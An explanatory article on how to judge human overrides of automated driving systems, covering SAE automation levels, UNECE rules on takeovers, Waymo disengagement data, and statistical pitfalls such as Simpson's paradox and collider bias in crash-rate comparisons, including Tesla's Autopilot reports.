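# Human overrides of automated driving: how to judge whether the human or the system should prevail

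## What does it mean for a human to overrule an automated driving system?

In 2018 a test driver for Waymo, which develops driverless taxis, took control of an automated minivan in Mountain View, California, and steered right to avoid a car moving toward the minivan's lane. The minivan hit and injured a motorcyclist who had just entered the right lane to pass, according to Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving*.

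An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated limits, for example on motorways or inside one city. An override is an action by which the human or the system replaces the other's driving decision. Often the human overrules the system by braking, steering or switching it off, as in Mountain View. Sometimes the system overrules the human, for example by braking while the driver's foot is on the accelerator. In both cases, the basic difficulty in judging which decision was right is that only one is carried out, so nobody sees what the other would have led to.

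### Who watches the road and who acts

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering body that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for overrides. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a one-page chart, distinguishes them by what the person in the driver's seat has to do.

SAE International calls Level 2 "partial driving automation". It is often loosely called driver assistance, which is the standard's name for Level 1. A Level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the human is still driving, even with both feet off the pedals, and must supervise constantly and step in whenever safety requires it. A Level 3 system monitors the road and drives in limited conditions, and the human must drive when the system requests it. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that an inattentive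 driver gets some time to prepare before taking over. A Level 4 system must handle its own failures without ever falling back on a driver, and the vehicle may have no pedals or steering wheel.

The levels differ most sharply over silent failures, meaning system errors that come with no warning. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that many countries apply, and two of them show the contrast. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2, a manufacturer may sell a system that cannot detect some of its own limits, so long as the manufacturer documents them and justifies to the approval authority why the system is still safe. The human is there to catch what the system misses. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers Level 3 lane keeping, requires the active system to recognise every situation in which it must hand back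 control. (Whether a given car manages this is another matter.)

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines levels of automation by the role the design expects each party to play, not by how well each party drives. A driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on is neglecting the role of driver but still has it. The level depends on which feature is engaged, so it can change during a trip. If a car was at Level 2, the driver was responsible for watching the road, but either the driver or the system might have handled the situation better.

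### What the vehicle does with two conflicting commands

The most familiar override is a hand or a foot on the controls. At Level 2, Regulation No 171 gives the driver's input priority, but the effect depends on the control:

- If the driver brakes harder than the system, the driver's braking wins, and speed assistance stays off until the driver takes a separate action to restore it.
- If the driver accelerates harder than the system, the driver wins again, but the system afterwards resumes control of the speed by itself.
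- If the driver turns the wheel, the steering assistance yields. The force this takes may not exceed 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

An override may last two seconds or may end the assistance, so anyone counting overrides needs to know which kind each one is.

At Level 3 the driver may have been using the car's display for something else a moment earlier, and the rules are stricter about what counts as a command. Regulation No. 157 applies to lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. Steering with a hand on the wheel switches the system off if the input passes a threshold of force and duration. The threshold filters out accidental knocks and varies with whether the driver seems attentive, judging by gaze and head movement. Braking harder than the system overrides its speed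 control, but switches off the whole system only if the driver is also holding the wheel. Otherwise the system keeps steering and requests that the driver take over. The accelerator is the weakest of the three controls because pressing it may override the system only as far as the car still meets the regulation's safety requirements.

The same regulation sets a fixed sequence for takeovers that the system requests. The system issues a warning and keeps driving. Within four seconds, the warning must escalate and include something the driver can feel, such as vibration. The system switches off if the driver takes hold of the wheel and the system confirms that the driver is attentive. If nobody responds, the car begins an automatic stop, no earlier than ten seconds after the request began unless there is a severe failure. The driver can still take over during the stop. Such a takeover involves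 little disagreement, since the system has already requested it, so it is not evidence that the driver thought the system was wrong.

Test vehicles carry a safety driver, a trained employee who monitors the system and can take control at any time. When the safety driver takes control, the vehicle follows the driver's commands instead of the system's. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) uses "disengagement" for any event that ends the automated mode. Some California rules count only certain safety-relevant disengagements, so totals under the two definitions are not comparable. Waymo's engineers can partly recover the system's discarded plan through counterfactual simulation, in which they feed the recorded sensor data back into the software and compute what the vehicle would have done next.

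Driverless cars have nobody on board to take the wheel, and humans influence them from a distance. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an interview about that year's edition of the standard, describes the new terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving" as one of its more important changes. Waymo's staff provide remote assistance, in the form of advice. According to Waymo (2024), the car contacts a human about a confusing scene but keeps using its own information while it waits and after the answer arrives. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. They respond to requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and the system can use or reject what they send. On that description, a remote worker cannot start an override, and the car follows its own command if the worker's conflicts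 with it.

In practice, it can be unclear whether a remote worker is advising an automated driving system or overruling it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American companies, records that all seven claimed their systems would ignore dangerous advice. It also cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Tesla's remote staff can also drive the car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour, so that their commands replace the system's. No company would disclose how often its staff intervene. Philip Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, suggests that a Waymo car asking for help arguably drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds. Waymo would answer that the car stays in control throughout.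 The school bus case gives some support to Koopman's view, because the car acted on the remote worker's mistake.

Sometimes the person who overrules a driverless car has no connection to the company that operates it. In early 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). An April 2026 proposal to a UN working group, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require an automated driving system to detect and respond to instructions from road safety agents, and would let manufacturers allow the agent to drive.

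The system can also act against the driver. Automatic emergency braking is the common example, but SAE International excludes it from its levels of driving automation because it intervenes only momentarily and the driver keeps driving. In Level 3 cars, Regulation No. 157 allows the system to weaken or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is creating an imminent collision risk. A risk is "imminent" when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared could no longer prevent the crash. This clause is hard to reconcile with the statement in the regulation's introduction that the driver can override the system "at any time".

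### Four outcomes of a disagreement

An override is needed if the system, left alone, would have caused harm that an intervention could have prevented or lessened. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether an override is needed and whether the human overrides the system.

| | The human overrides | The human does not override |
|---|---|---|
| **Override needed** | Needed and made | Missed override |
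| **Override not needed** | Unnecessary override | The system rightly carries on |

A crash is not necessarily a missed override. For example, no override was missed if a truck ran a red light and no driver could have avoided it. An override can also be needed and still go badly, as when the system is heading for a minor collision and the human swerves into a worse one.

The overrides in the two boxes on the left are hard to tell apart because both kinds usually end in a disengagement and no crash. Schwall and colleagues used simulations to separate them. In more than 99.9% of disengagements, the simulated car touched nothing. Over 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019, they found 29 disengagements after which the car would probably have made contact with something or someone if the human had not intervened. Those 29 are the best candidates for needed overrides, though Schwall and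 colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive. Not all of the others were unnecessary overrides, because only a tiny fraction of disengagements had anything to do with safety. A safety driver who switches the system off to park at the depot, for example, has not disagreed with it. The Mountain View takeover was an unnecessary override if Waymo's own simulation of it is correct.

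The table also applies when a system overrides a human. The school bus case was a missed override by the system, which should have rejected the human's advice but did not.

### Judging an event and assigning authority

Who made the better decision in one event and who should have authority in that kind of situation are different questions, and they can have opposite answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 cars meet the same kind of sudden cut-in. If no human intervened, 4 of the cars would crash. If humans took over every time, they would avoid 3 of those crashes but cause 9 new ones, for a total of 10. The human's decision would be clearly better in three events, but a rule that gives humans priority in cut-ins would cause six more crashes overall.

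Judging an event means comparing two courses of action in one set of circumstances, and hindsight is allowed. A rule about authority has to be set beforehand, so it can use only what the car or the driver can recognise at the time. It also has to account for all the uneventful cases in the bottom right of the table, which hardly anyone investigates. The rule also depends on how finely one sorts situations. An opinion piece in Streetsblog argues that a robotaxi can be safer than a human driver overall and still cause serious trouble when an ambulance needs to get through a junction or an officer waves traffic through against the signal. The piece calls for rules on when a person with legitimate authority may override the car, which could still leave the system in charge of ordinary driving.

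Even for a single event, the outcome is a poor guide to whether the decision was good, because it also depends on luck. A decision should be judged by what the decider could have known and the time available to act. Suppose that braking in some emergency carries a 1% chance of a crash and swerving carries 5%. Of 10,000 drivers who brake, about 100 will crash. An investigator who reads only those 100 files may well conclude that the drivers should have swerved, although about 500 of the 10,000 would have crashed if they had all swerved. Good outcomes can mislead too. A driver who falls asleep while using a Level 2 system has made a bad decision, even if they get home unhurt.

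The human and the system may also have different information. A driver may make a reasonable decision after a quick glance while the system is tracking a motorcycle that the driver cannot see behind the car. Even if the driver is not to blame for that decision, it may be better for the system to have authority in such situations.

### Crash rate and exposure

Assigning authority requires counting over many events, and a count of crashes means little until one divides it by exposure, the amount of driving over which the crashes occurred:

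crash rate = number of crashes ÷ exposure

Exposure is usually measured in miles. Schwall and colleagues list 18 actual contacts in about 6.1 million miles, or roughly 3 per million miles. That total includes 65,000 miles driven with no human behind the wheel, with one collision, or about 15 per million miles. The fivefold difference between these rates is nearly worthless as evidence because the driverless rate rests on a single collision. A standard 95% interval for that rate, using the Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare events), runs from about 0.4 to 86 per million miles.

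The numerator also needs care. The 18 contacts include events as minor as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car, so comparing them with police-recorded human crashes would be misleading. Analysts also have to decide whether to attribute each crash to the human or the system. Waymo called the Mountain View crash a "manual" collision because a human was steering, although he had taken over only moments before. Contacts with a safety driver on board reflect the human and the system working together, so they do not give the crash rate of either alone.

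Automated cars and human drivers also cover their miles under different conditions. Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove on roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour, and stopped driverless operation during heavy rain and dust storms. Human drivers in the same region also use motorways, and some drive through the storms.

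## How can crash totals point one way and every subgroup the other?

Suppose humans and an automated driving system (ADS) each drive 100 million miles, the humans mostly during the day and the ADS mostly at night. Rates are in crashes per million miles.

| Invented numbers | Human miles | Human crashes | Human rate | ADS miles | ADS crashes | ADS rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Day** | 80 million | 160 | 2.0 | 20 million | 30 | 1.5 |
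| **Night** | 20 million | 120 | 6.0 | 80 million | 400 | 5.0 |
| **Total** | 100 million | 280 | 2.8 | 100 million | 430 | 4.3 |

The ADS crashes less often than humans both by day (1.5 against 2) and by night (5 against 6), but about 54% more often overall (4.3 against 2.8). The ADS is therefore the better choice for a trip at noon or at midnight, although a report that gave only the totals would favour the human.

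This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison holds in every subgroup but reverses in the pooled data. The statistician Udny Yule warned in 1903 that mixing distinct records can produce fallacies. *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables* (Simpson, 1951) gives the example that led to the paradox's name, although the association in that example disappears in the pooled table instead of reversing.

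The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes a full reversal in real data from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger share of cases ended in death in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China. This can only happen if a larger share of Italy's cases were in age groups where the disease is more often fatal.

### Why the total reverses

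A total crash rate is a weighted average of the subgroup rates. Each weight is the share of the driver's miles that falls in that subgroup:

total rate = (share of miles by day × day rate) + (share of miles by night × night rate)

H: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.6 + 1.2 = 2.8

ADS: 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 5 = 0.3 + 4.0 = 4.3

The ADS has the lower crash rate in both subgroups, but it does 80% of its driving at night, when both it and human drivers crash more. Humans do only 20% of their driving at night, so the ADS can still have the higher crash rate overall.

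One can also work out how much of the gap comes from the driving and how much from the mix of miles. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, a history of these methods, describe a way of doing this that Evelyn Kitagawa proposed in 1955. For the part due to driving, one multiplies the difference between the two drivers' rates in each subgroup by the average of their two shares, which here is 0.5 for both day and night:

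0.5 × (1.5 − 2) + 0.5 × (5 − 6) = −0.75

For the part due to the mix, one multiplies the difference between their shares by the average of their two rates:

(0.2 − 0.8) × 1.75 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 5.5 = +2.25

The ADS's better driving lowers its total by 0.75 relative to the human total, but its night-heavy schedule raises it by 2.25. The net effect is the gap of 1.5 between the ADS's 4.3 and the human total of 2.8.

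A smaller difference in schedules can also cause a reversal. If humans still drive 20% of their miles at night, the ADS looks worse overall once it drives more than about 37% of its miles at night.

Time of day is a confounder because it affects both who is driving and how likely a crash is. A reversal requires both links. If night driving were no more dangerous than day driving, the difference in schedules would not matter, and if both drivers had the same schedule, the danger of the night would raise both totals alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a reversal is also impossible if the two drivers' ranges of rates do not overlap. In the table they do overlap, because the ADS's night rate of 5 is higher than the human day rate of 2. If the ADS's night rate were 1.8, the ADS would have a lower total crash rate than humans on any schedule.

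The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites simulations suggesting that reversals occur in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. This doesn't reassure me much about driving data, because nobody assigns miles to human or automated driving at random.

Developers launch their systems where they do well, and drivers turn on assistance where the road is easy. Overrides also shift miles from the system to the human. If a human takes over whenever it snows, the snowy miles and the crashes on them are counted as the human's.

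### Giving both drivers the same mix

Standardisation removes the effect of the schedule by recomputing both crash rates as if both drivers had driven the same mix of conditions:

standardised rate = sum over all conditions of (share of that condition in the chosen mix × the driver's own rate in it)

On the human mix, the ADS's rate is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.2, against 2.8 for humans. On the ADS's mix, the human rate is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.2, against 4.3 for the ADS. The ADS comes out ahead both times, but the size of its advantage depends on the mix:

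| Chosen mix | Human rate | ADS rate | Difference | ADS lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day only | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Human mix (20% night) | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 21% |
| ADS mix (80% night) | 5.2 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 17% |
| Night only | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 17% |

As the share of night driving rises, the advantage grows when measured in crashes avoided but shrinks when measured as a percentage, so one analyst could report a growing benefit and another a shrinking one from the same data.

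In the middle rows, the estimate based on the human mix is that the ADS would avoid 60 crashes per 100 million miles if it took over the driving that humans do now. The estimate based on the ADS mix is that humans would have had 90 more crashes per 100 million miles than the ADS if they had driven its miles. Both estimates assume that time of day is the only relevant difference between the two sets of miles.

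Keiding and Clayton report that Karl Pearson and J. F. Tocher pointed out this dependence in 1915, adding that people would usually object to any one choice of mix. In the invented table, the choice cannot change the winner because the ADS is better in both subgroups. If the ADS were better by day and worse by night, the mix could decide the winner, so an analyst who chose the mix after seeing the results could choose the winner. The subgroup rates are more useful for assigning authority than any average of them, because whether the ADS should drive at night depends only on the night row.

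Splitting the data makes the comparisons less precise. If the counts in the table vary by chance as Poisson counts do, the misleading gap between the totals is more than five times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error), far above the factor of about two that analysts usually require. The day gap is only 1.6 times its standard error and the night gap 1.7 times. The standardised gap is 2.1 times its standard error on the human mix and 1.9 times on the ADS mix. The misleading comparison therefore looks the most certain, and collecting more miles on the same schedules would make it look even more certain.

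Standardising for one condition also leaves every other condition uncorrected. Keiding and Clayton retell an example that the Danish economist Harald Westergaard published in 1882. In his data, 341 Danish doctors died between 1815 and 1870. At the national death rates for men of their age, 301 would have died, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But many doctors lived in Copenhagen and the provincial towns, where death rates were higher. At the rates for men of their age in the same kind of district, 392 would have died, so medicine looked healthy. Westergaard advised subdividing the data until further division no longer changed the result. With crash data, the groups soon contain too few crashes to compare, and some subdivisions make the comparison misleading. Identifying those subdivisions requires knowledge of causes that the data alone cannot provide.

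### Tesla's Autopilot reports, 2018 to 2021

Tesla's early safety reports showed an advantage for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, that nearly disappeared after standardisation. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, analysed eleven quarterly reports, from the third quarter of 2018 to the first quarter of 2021. Before standardisation, Teslas on Autopilot averaged 43% fewer crashes per mile than Teslas driven without Autopilot but with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

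Goodall classes Autopilot as Level 2 and the active safety features as Level 1. (The abstract of the manuscript lists them as Levels 3 and 2, which contradicts the text.) Both groups therefore had human drivers, and the results are not direct evidence about an ADS. Tesla also counted a crash against Autopilot if the feature had switched off less than five seconds before impact, so the count included crashes that followed a last-moment takeover. Waymo, by contrast, recorded its Mountain View crash as a manual one.

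The obvious confounder is the type of road. Drivers used Autopilot mainly on freeways (motorways), where crashes per mile are less common. Tesla published neither crash counts nor mileages, let alone a breakdown by road, so Goodall had to bring in two other sources:

- A study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recorded 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, over 323,384 miles, many of them around Boston. Roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, which Goodall treats as freeways, made up 93% of Autopilot miles and 30% of the other miles.
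- SHRP 2, an American research programme, recorded about 3,500 people driving their own cars between 2012 and 2014. After weighting for age, they had 386 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 elsewhere, counting crashes that were severe or serious enough to report to the police. The ratio between the two rates is 2.01.

Goodall then assumed that the human ratio of 2.01 also holds for Teslas, with or without Autopilot. That makes it possible to recover the missing subgroup rates from a total. In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot's total was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If F is its freeway rate, then:

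0.93 × F + 0.07 × 2.01 × F = 23.9

This gives about 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. Goodall standardised these rates to the SHRP 2 mix, which is 28% freeway:

0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6

The rate for Teslas with only active safety features barely changed, from 48.8 to 49.5, because their mix was already close to SHRP 2's. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter fell from 51% to 22%. Averaged over all eleven quarters, it fell from 43% to 10%.

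The comparison reversed in two quarters, but not on average. In one of those quarters, the fourth of 2019, Autopilot's rate was lower before the adjustment (32.6 against 47.6) and higher after it (52.6 against 48.3). Both reversals are in calculated rates, because Tesla never published Autopilot crashes by road type.

### How far to trust the 10%

The weakest point is the assumption that Autopilot's crash rate rises off the freeway by the same factor as a human's. Until shortly before the study, Tesla recommended Autopilot only for freeways, so it might do much worse elsewhere. If it crashed four times as often per mile off freeways, the total for the first quarter of 2021 would imply about 20 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 79 elsewhere, compared with 29 and 57 for Teslas without Autopilot. Autopilot would then have the higher overall rate on the SHRP 2 mix of roads, roughly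 62 against 49. Non-freeway roads make up 72% of that mix but only 7% of Autopilot's miles, so most of the standardised rate comes from the assumption and very little from Autopilot's own record on those roads.

Yule observed that when the ratio between two sets of rates is the same in every subgroup, changing the weights makes no difference to the comparison. Because Goodall applies a ratio of 2.01 to both groups of Teslas, Autopilot's percentage advantage would be the same on any mix of roads. The size of that advantage, however, depends heavily on Goodall's ratio. The average advantage would be about 26% with a ratio of 1.5, and there would be none with a ratio of 2.3.

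The right ratio also depends on which crashes are counted. Tesla counted those in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed. Goodall judged SHRP 2's severe and police-reportable crashes to be the closest match, but warned that the match was unlikely to be perfect. Those crashes, however, occurred at 668 per 100 million miles overall, more than ten times the typical rate in Tesla's reports. SHRP 2's airbag crashes, at 27 per 100 million miles, look much closer to Tesla's, and they were about as common on freeways (29) as elsewhere (26). With that ratio, the adjustment would not reduce Autopilot's 43% advantage. But the airbag figures rest on roughly nine crashes, too few to establish any ratio. The 43% is therefore poor evidence that Autopilot made driving safer, and the adjusted figure of 10% is a rough estimate that could easily be wrong in either direction.

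Other confounders remain within each type of road. Goodall notes that drivers often switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, and both manoeuvres carry extra risk. Some of the hardest freeway miles are therefore counted as manual driving, which makes Autopilot look better even in a freeway-only comparison. Goodall also adjusted for the age of Tesla owners, which raised the estimated crash rates by about 11%. This adjustment matters when comparing Teslas with the general public, but it has little effect on the comparison between the two groups of Teslas, because Goodall used the same owner ages for both.

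Better data would replace some of these assumptions. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), researchers at Waymo, calculated separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets, so that a developer can compare each part of its driving with the matching human rate. Tesla instead made its reports less detailed. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) describes how Tesla revised its past figures in January 2023 and merged all driving without Autopilot into one category. Automatic emergency braking switches itself on at the start of every drive, so one would expect the merged rate to be close to the old rate with active safety features, but it was close to the old rate without them. The revision raised the average comparison rate for the same eleven quarters from 48.7 to 71.3 crashes per 100 million miles, and Goodall could not establish why. Autopilot's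 crash rates changed only slightly on average, but its apparent advantage, before any adjustment for road type, grew from 43% to about 61%.

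## Should one trust the total or the subgroups?

In the day and night table, the subgroups give the right answer, and Goodall had good reason to adjust Tesla's figures for road type. But subgroups are not always more reliable than the total. Suppose humans and an ADS drive the same streets at the same hours, and an analyst sorts their miles by travel speed. Rates are again in crashes per million miles.

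| Invented numbers | Human miles | Human crashes | Human rate | ADS miles | ADS crashes | ADS rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 20 million | 20 | 1.0 | 80 million | 96 | 1.2 |
| **Fast** | 80 million | 320 | 4.0 | 20 million | 90 | 4.5 |
| **Total** | 100 million | 340 | 3.4 | 100 million | 186 | 1.86 |

The ADS crashes more often than humans at either speed but 45% less often overall, because it drives slowly where humans drive fast. Its streets were no easier, so the total is the right guide here, and a passenger who wants to arrive unhurt should take the ADS. Standardising to the human mix of speeds would give the ADS a rate of 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.84, which is 13% higher than the human rate. At best, that figure estimates what would happen if the ADS had to drive at human speeds.

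If the rows were instead labeled "quiet streets" and "busy roads", with the same numbers, and a dispatcher sent the ADS mostly to quiet streets, the subgroups would be right. Humans would be safer on both kinds of road, and the ADS would have the better total only because it got the easier work. No calculation on the table can distinguish these two cases, because the numbers are identical, so one has to know what causes what. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, credits the statisticians Lindley and Novick with showing in 1981 that the same data can call for the combined table in one context and the separate tables in another.

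Pearl's "sure-thing" theorem explains the difference. If an action makes an event more likely in every subgroup and does not change the subgroups' relative sizes, it also makes the event more likely overall. Putting an ADS in charge of a trip does not change whether the trip happens at night, so the reversal in the day and night table had to come from the schedules. Using an ADS does change how many miles are driven slowly, so it can really be worse at each speed and better overall.

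Dong, Cai and Zhao object that Pearl's insistence on a causal setting for the paradox is somewhat ad hoc. Their objection concerns what should be called a paradox. Choosing between the human and the system still requires a causal account, because the choice depends on how each would affect the outcome.

### Three causal diagrams

A causal diagram is a set of arrows, each running from a cause to its effect. For time of day, the diagram is:

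driver ← time of day → crash, together with driver → crash

("Driver" here means whichever of the two, human or ADS, is driving.) The arrow from driver to crash is the effect one wants to measure. The other route leaves "driver" through an arrow that points into it, so Pearl calls it a back-door path. It would link the ADS with crashes even if both drivers drove equally well. Comparing the drivers within each period of the day blocks this path, and the back-door adjustment formula then combines the periods:

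crash rate if driver d drove every mile = sum over all conditions z of (share of all miles in condition z × crash rate of driver d in condition z)

This is standardisation to the mix of all miles, human and automated together. In the day and night table, half of all miles are at night, so the formula gives 3.25 for the ADS and 4.0 for humans. Comparing the totals would give the same answer in an ideal experiment where a coin toss before each trip decided who drove.

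The formula works only if z blocks every back-door path and is not an effect of who drives. One variable rarely blocks every path, so z usually has to combine several, such as time of day, weather and district.

For speed, the arrows run differently:

driver → speed → crash, together with driver → crash

Speed is a mediator, a step between the cause and its effect. No arrow points into "driver", so there is no back-door path to block. Adjusting for speed would remove the part of the ADS's effect that comes from driving slowly. The coin-toss experiment would let each driver set its own speed and reproduce the totals of 1.86 and 3.4.

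An engineer may still want to know how well the ADS steers and brakes at a given speed, but the subgroup rates can mislead here too. Suppose humans slow down only in the rain, while the ADS drives slowly in all weather. The "slow" row then compares human driving in rain with ADS driving in mostly dry weather, which makes the ADS look better than it is. The engineer would have to adjust for rain as well as speed.

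Crash databases involve a third diagram, because driving enters them only if it ends in a crash, and often only in a severe one:

driver → speed → severe crash, and driver → error → severe crash, with data only where a severe crash occurred

Pearl illustrates the problem with two coins. The tosses are independent, but among pairs with at least one tail, a head on the first coin guarantees a tail on the second. Similarly, if severe crashes come from either high speed or a driving error, a slow car in a database of severe crashes probably got there through an error, even if slow cars make no more errors than fast ones. Statisticians call this collider bias because, in a causal diagram, the arrows from the two causes meet at the variable that determines which cases are included.

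Dufournet, Lanoy and colleagues (2016), in *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology*, examined how selection bias affects studies that compare at-fault with not-at-fault drivers in crash records. One such study covered 4,059 drivers in French fatal crashes in 2011 and estimated that the odds of being at fault were about 18 times higher for drivers under the influence of alcohol. In the same crash data, these drivers were also going about 14 km/h faster. Higher speed makes some crashes that drunk drivers did not cause fatal, which adds drunk drivers to the not-at-fault comparison group. The true effect of alcohol is therefore probably larger than the estimate.

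A factor that lowers speed has the opposite bias. *Magnitude of selection bias in road safety epidemiology, a primer* (Dufournet, 2018) calculated the size of this bias in a theoretical model and found that the estimate and the true effect could differ by a factor of up to five. A factor that reduces speed enough (roughly, from 73% of drivers going fast to 27%) can appear to raise the risk even though it reduces it. Neither paper deals with automation, but an ADS that drives slowly has the same place in the diagram, so fault comparisons restricted to severe crashes could make it look worse than it is.

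Pearl shows that adjusting only for things that were settled before the trip began is not enough to avoid such errors. Suppose a city puts streets on a watch list if they have hotels or poor sight lines. Hotels attract robotaxis but do not affect crashes, while poor sight lines cause crashes but do not affect who drives. The unadjusted comparison is fair. But every listed street without hotels has poor sight lines, and humans do relatively more of the driving there, so adjusting for the list makes humans look worse than they are.

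Pearl also constructs a diagram with five variables in which each further adjustment switches whether the divided or the pooled data give the right answer. Westergaard's advice to keep subdividing until the result stops changing is therefore unsafe.

### Is the condition given or chosen?

Traffic density and route are harder to classify than time of day or speed. A useful test is whether the condition would have been different if the other driver had made the same trip. If so, it is part of how the driver drives. Otherwise, it was outside the driver's control, and analysts should adjust for it if it also differs between the two fleets and affects crashes.

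A robotaxi customer chooses the start and the destination, and the ADS chooses the streets in between. If the ADS goes around an awkward junction, the detour should count in its favor, but a street-by-street comparison would leave that out. If the company instead refuses all trips that need the junction, human drivers have to make those trips, so the analyst should adjust for the junction. The analyst should likewise adjust for the weather if the company stops its cars during storms.

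Density can be given and chosen at once. An operator may send its cars downtown because the customers are there, while the software steers around the worst congestion. Adjusting for the density each car actually met would remove the benefit of the detours, and adjusting for nothing would penalise the ADS for working downtown. A reasonable compromise is to adjust for the usual density on the direct route at that hour, which neither driver influences much. (A slow ADS may also create a queue behind it. Crashes in that queue are effects of the ADS, although it may not appear in any of the reports.)

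The right adjustment also depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to replace human taxis needs crash rates over whole trips, but to decide whether a human should take over at a particular junction, they need the human's and the system's crash rates at that junction, with each approaching at its usual speed.

### Shares of crashes and odds ratios

American operators must report crashes of their automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). As Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo point out, these public reports lack exposure figures such as miles travelled. They do record the light and the weather, so it is tempting to look at how the crashes divide between conditions. But a share of crashes is not a crash rate:

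share of crashes at night = share of miles at night × night rate ÷ total rate

In the day and night table, 93% of the ADS's crashes happen at night, against 43% of human crashes. A headline could report both figures accurately, but the ADS crashes less often per mile at night than humans do. Its share is high mainly because so much of its driving is at night.

Case-control studies can estimate relative risk without counting every mile. Normally, the cases are crashes and the controls are a sample of driving without crashes, which shows how common each condition is on the road. If darkness is more common among the cases than among the controls, it is associated with crashing. The usual measure is the odds ratio, which divides the odds of darkness among cases by the odds among controls. For rare events such as crashes, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk.

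Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, used a different design, in which the controls are also crashes. They matched each of 548 Californian ADS crashes with five crashes of human-driven cars, controlling for place, road type, day of the week and time of day. The odds ratio for dawn or dusk was 5.25 (95% interval 2.55 to 10.79). The study includes no driving without a crash, so it cannot support the abstract's claim that ADS crashes occur 5.25 times as often as human crashes at dawn and dusk.

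Crashes equal miles times the crash rate, so an odds ratio between two sets of crashes is the product of two parts:

odds ratio = (ADS's dark-to-light ratio of miles ÷ humans' dark-to-light ratio of miles) × (ADS's dark-to-light ratio of rates ÷ humans' dark-to-light ratio of rates)

In the day and night table, the first part is 4 ÷ 0.25 = 16 and the second is 3.33 ÷ 3 = 1.11. Multiplying them gives the odds ratio, 17.8, and nearly all of it comes from the schedules.

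Matching on place and time should bring the first part closer to 1. Even if matching made it exactly 1, an odds ratio of 5.25 would mean only that the ADS's crash rate relative to humans is higher at dawn and dusk than in other light. If the ADS had a tenth of the human crash rate in other light, it would have about half the human rate at dawn and dusk. Matching also leaves little variation in light to study, because the light at a fixed clock time depends mostly on the season. Before matching, dawn and dusk accounted for 3.5% of automated crashes and 4.9% of human ones, though the automated figure includes Level 2 cars.

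Odds ratios between crashes are more informative when there is good reason to think the miles cancel out. Fotios, Robbins and Uttley (2021) describe a method for isolating the effect of darkness. The hour from five to six in the evening is dark for part of the year and light for the rest, while an hour around noon is always light. In an invented example, the evening hour has 66 crashes on days when it is dark and 40 on an equal number of days when it is light, and the noon hour has 55 and 50 on those same days. The odds ratio is (66 ÷ 40) ÷ (55 ÷ 50) = 1.5. Dividing by the noon ratio adjusts for winter weather and other seasonal changes, so the remaining 50% increase estimates the effect of darkness. This assumes that the seasons change traffic by the same proportion in both hours.

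### Estimating risk without mileage

Another method, quasi-induced exposure, uses the crashes themselves to estimate how much each group drives. It dates from the late 1960s, according to *Quasi induced exposure revisited*. In a crash between two vehicles where only one driver made a mistake, the other driver was there more or less by chance. These innocent drivers should therefore be a random sample of the drivers on the road. Zhang, Cai and Li (2023), in *The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions*, give the formula:

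involvement ratio = group's share of at-fault drivers ÷ group's share of innocent drivers

If robotaxis make up 4% of the innocent drivers in a city's multi-vehicle crashes and 2% of those at fault, the ratio of their at-fault share to their innocent share is 0.5, so they cause half as many of these crashes as their presence on the road would predict. Both shares come from the same streets and hours, which removes much of the confounding without any mileage data. The ratio is relative, so it doesn't give the number of crashes per mile. It also leaves out single-vehicle crashes, which have no innocent driver.

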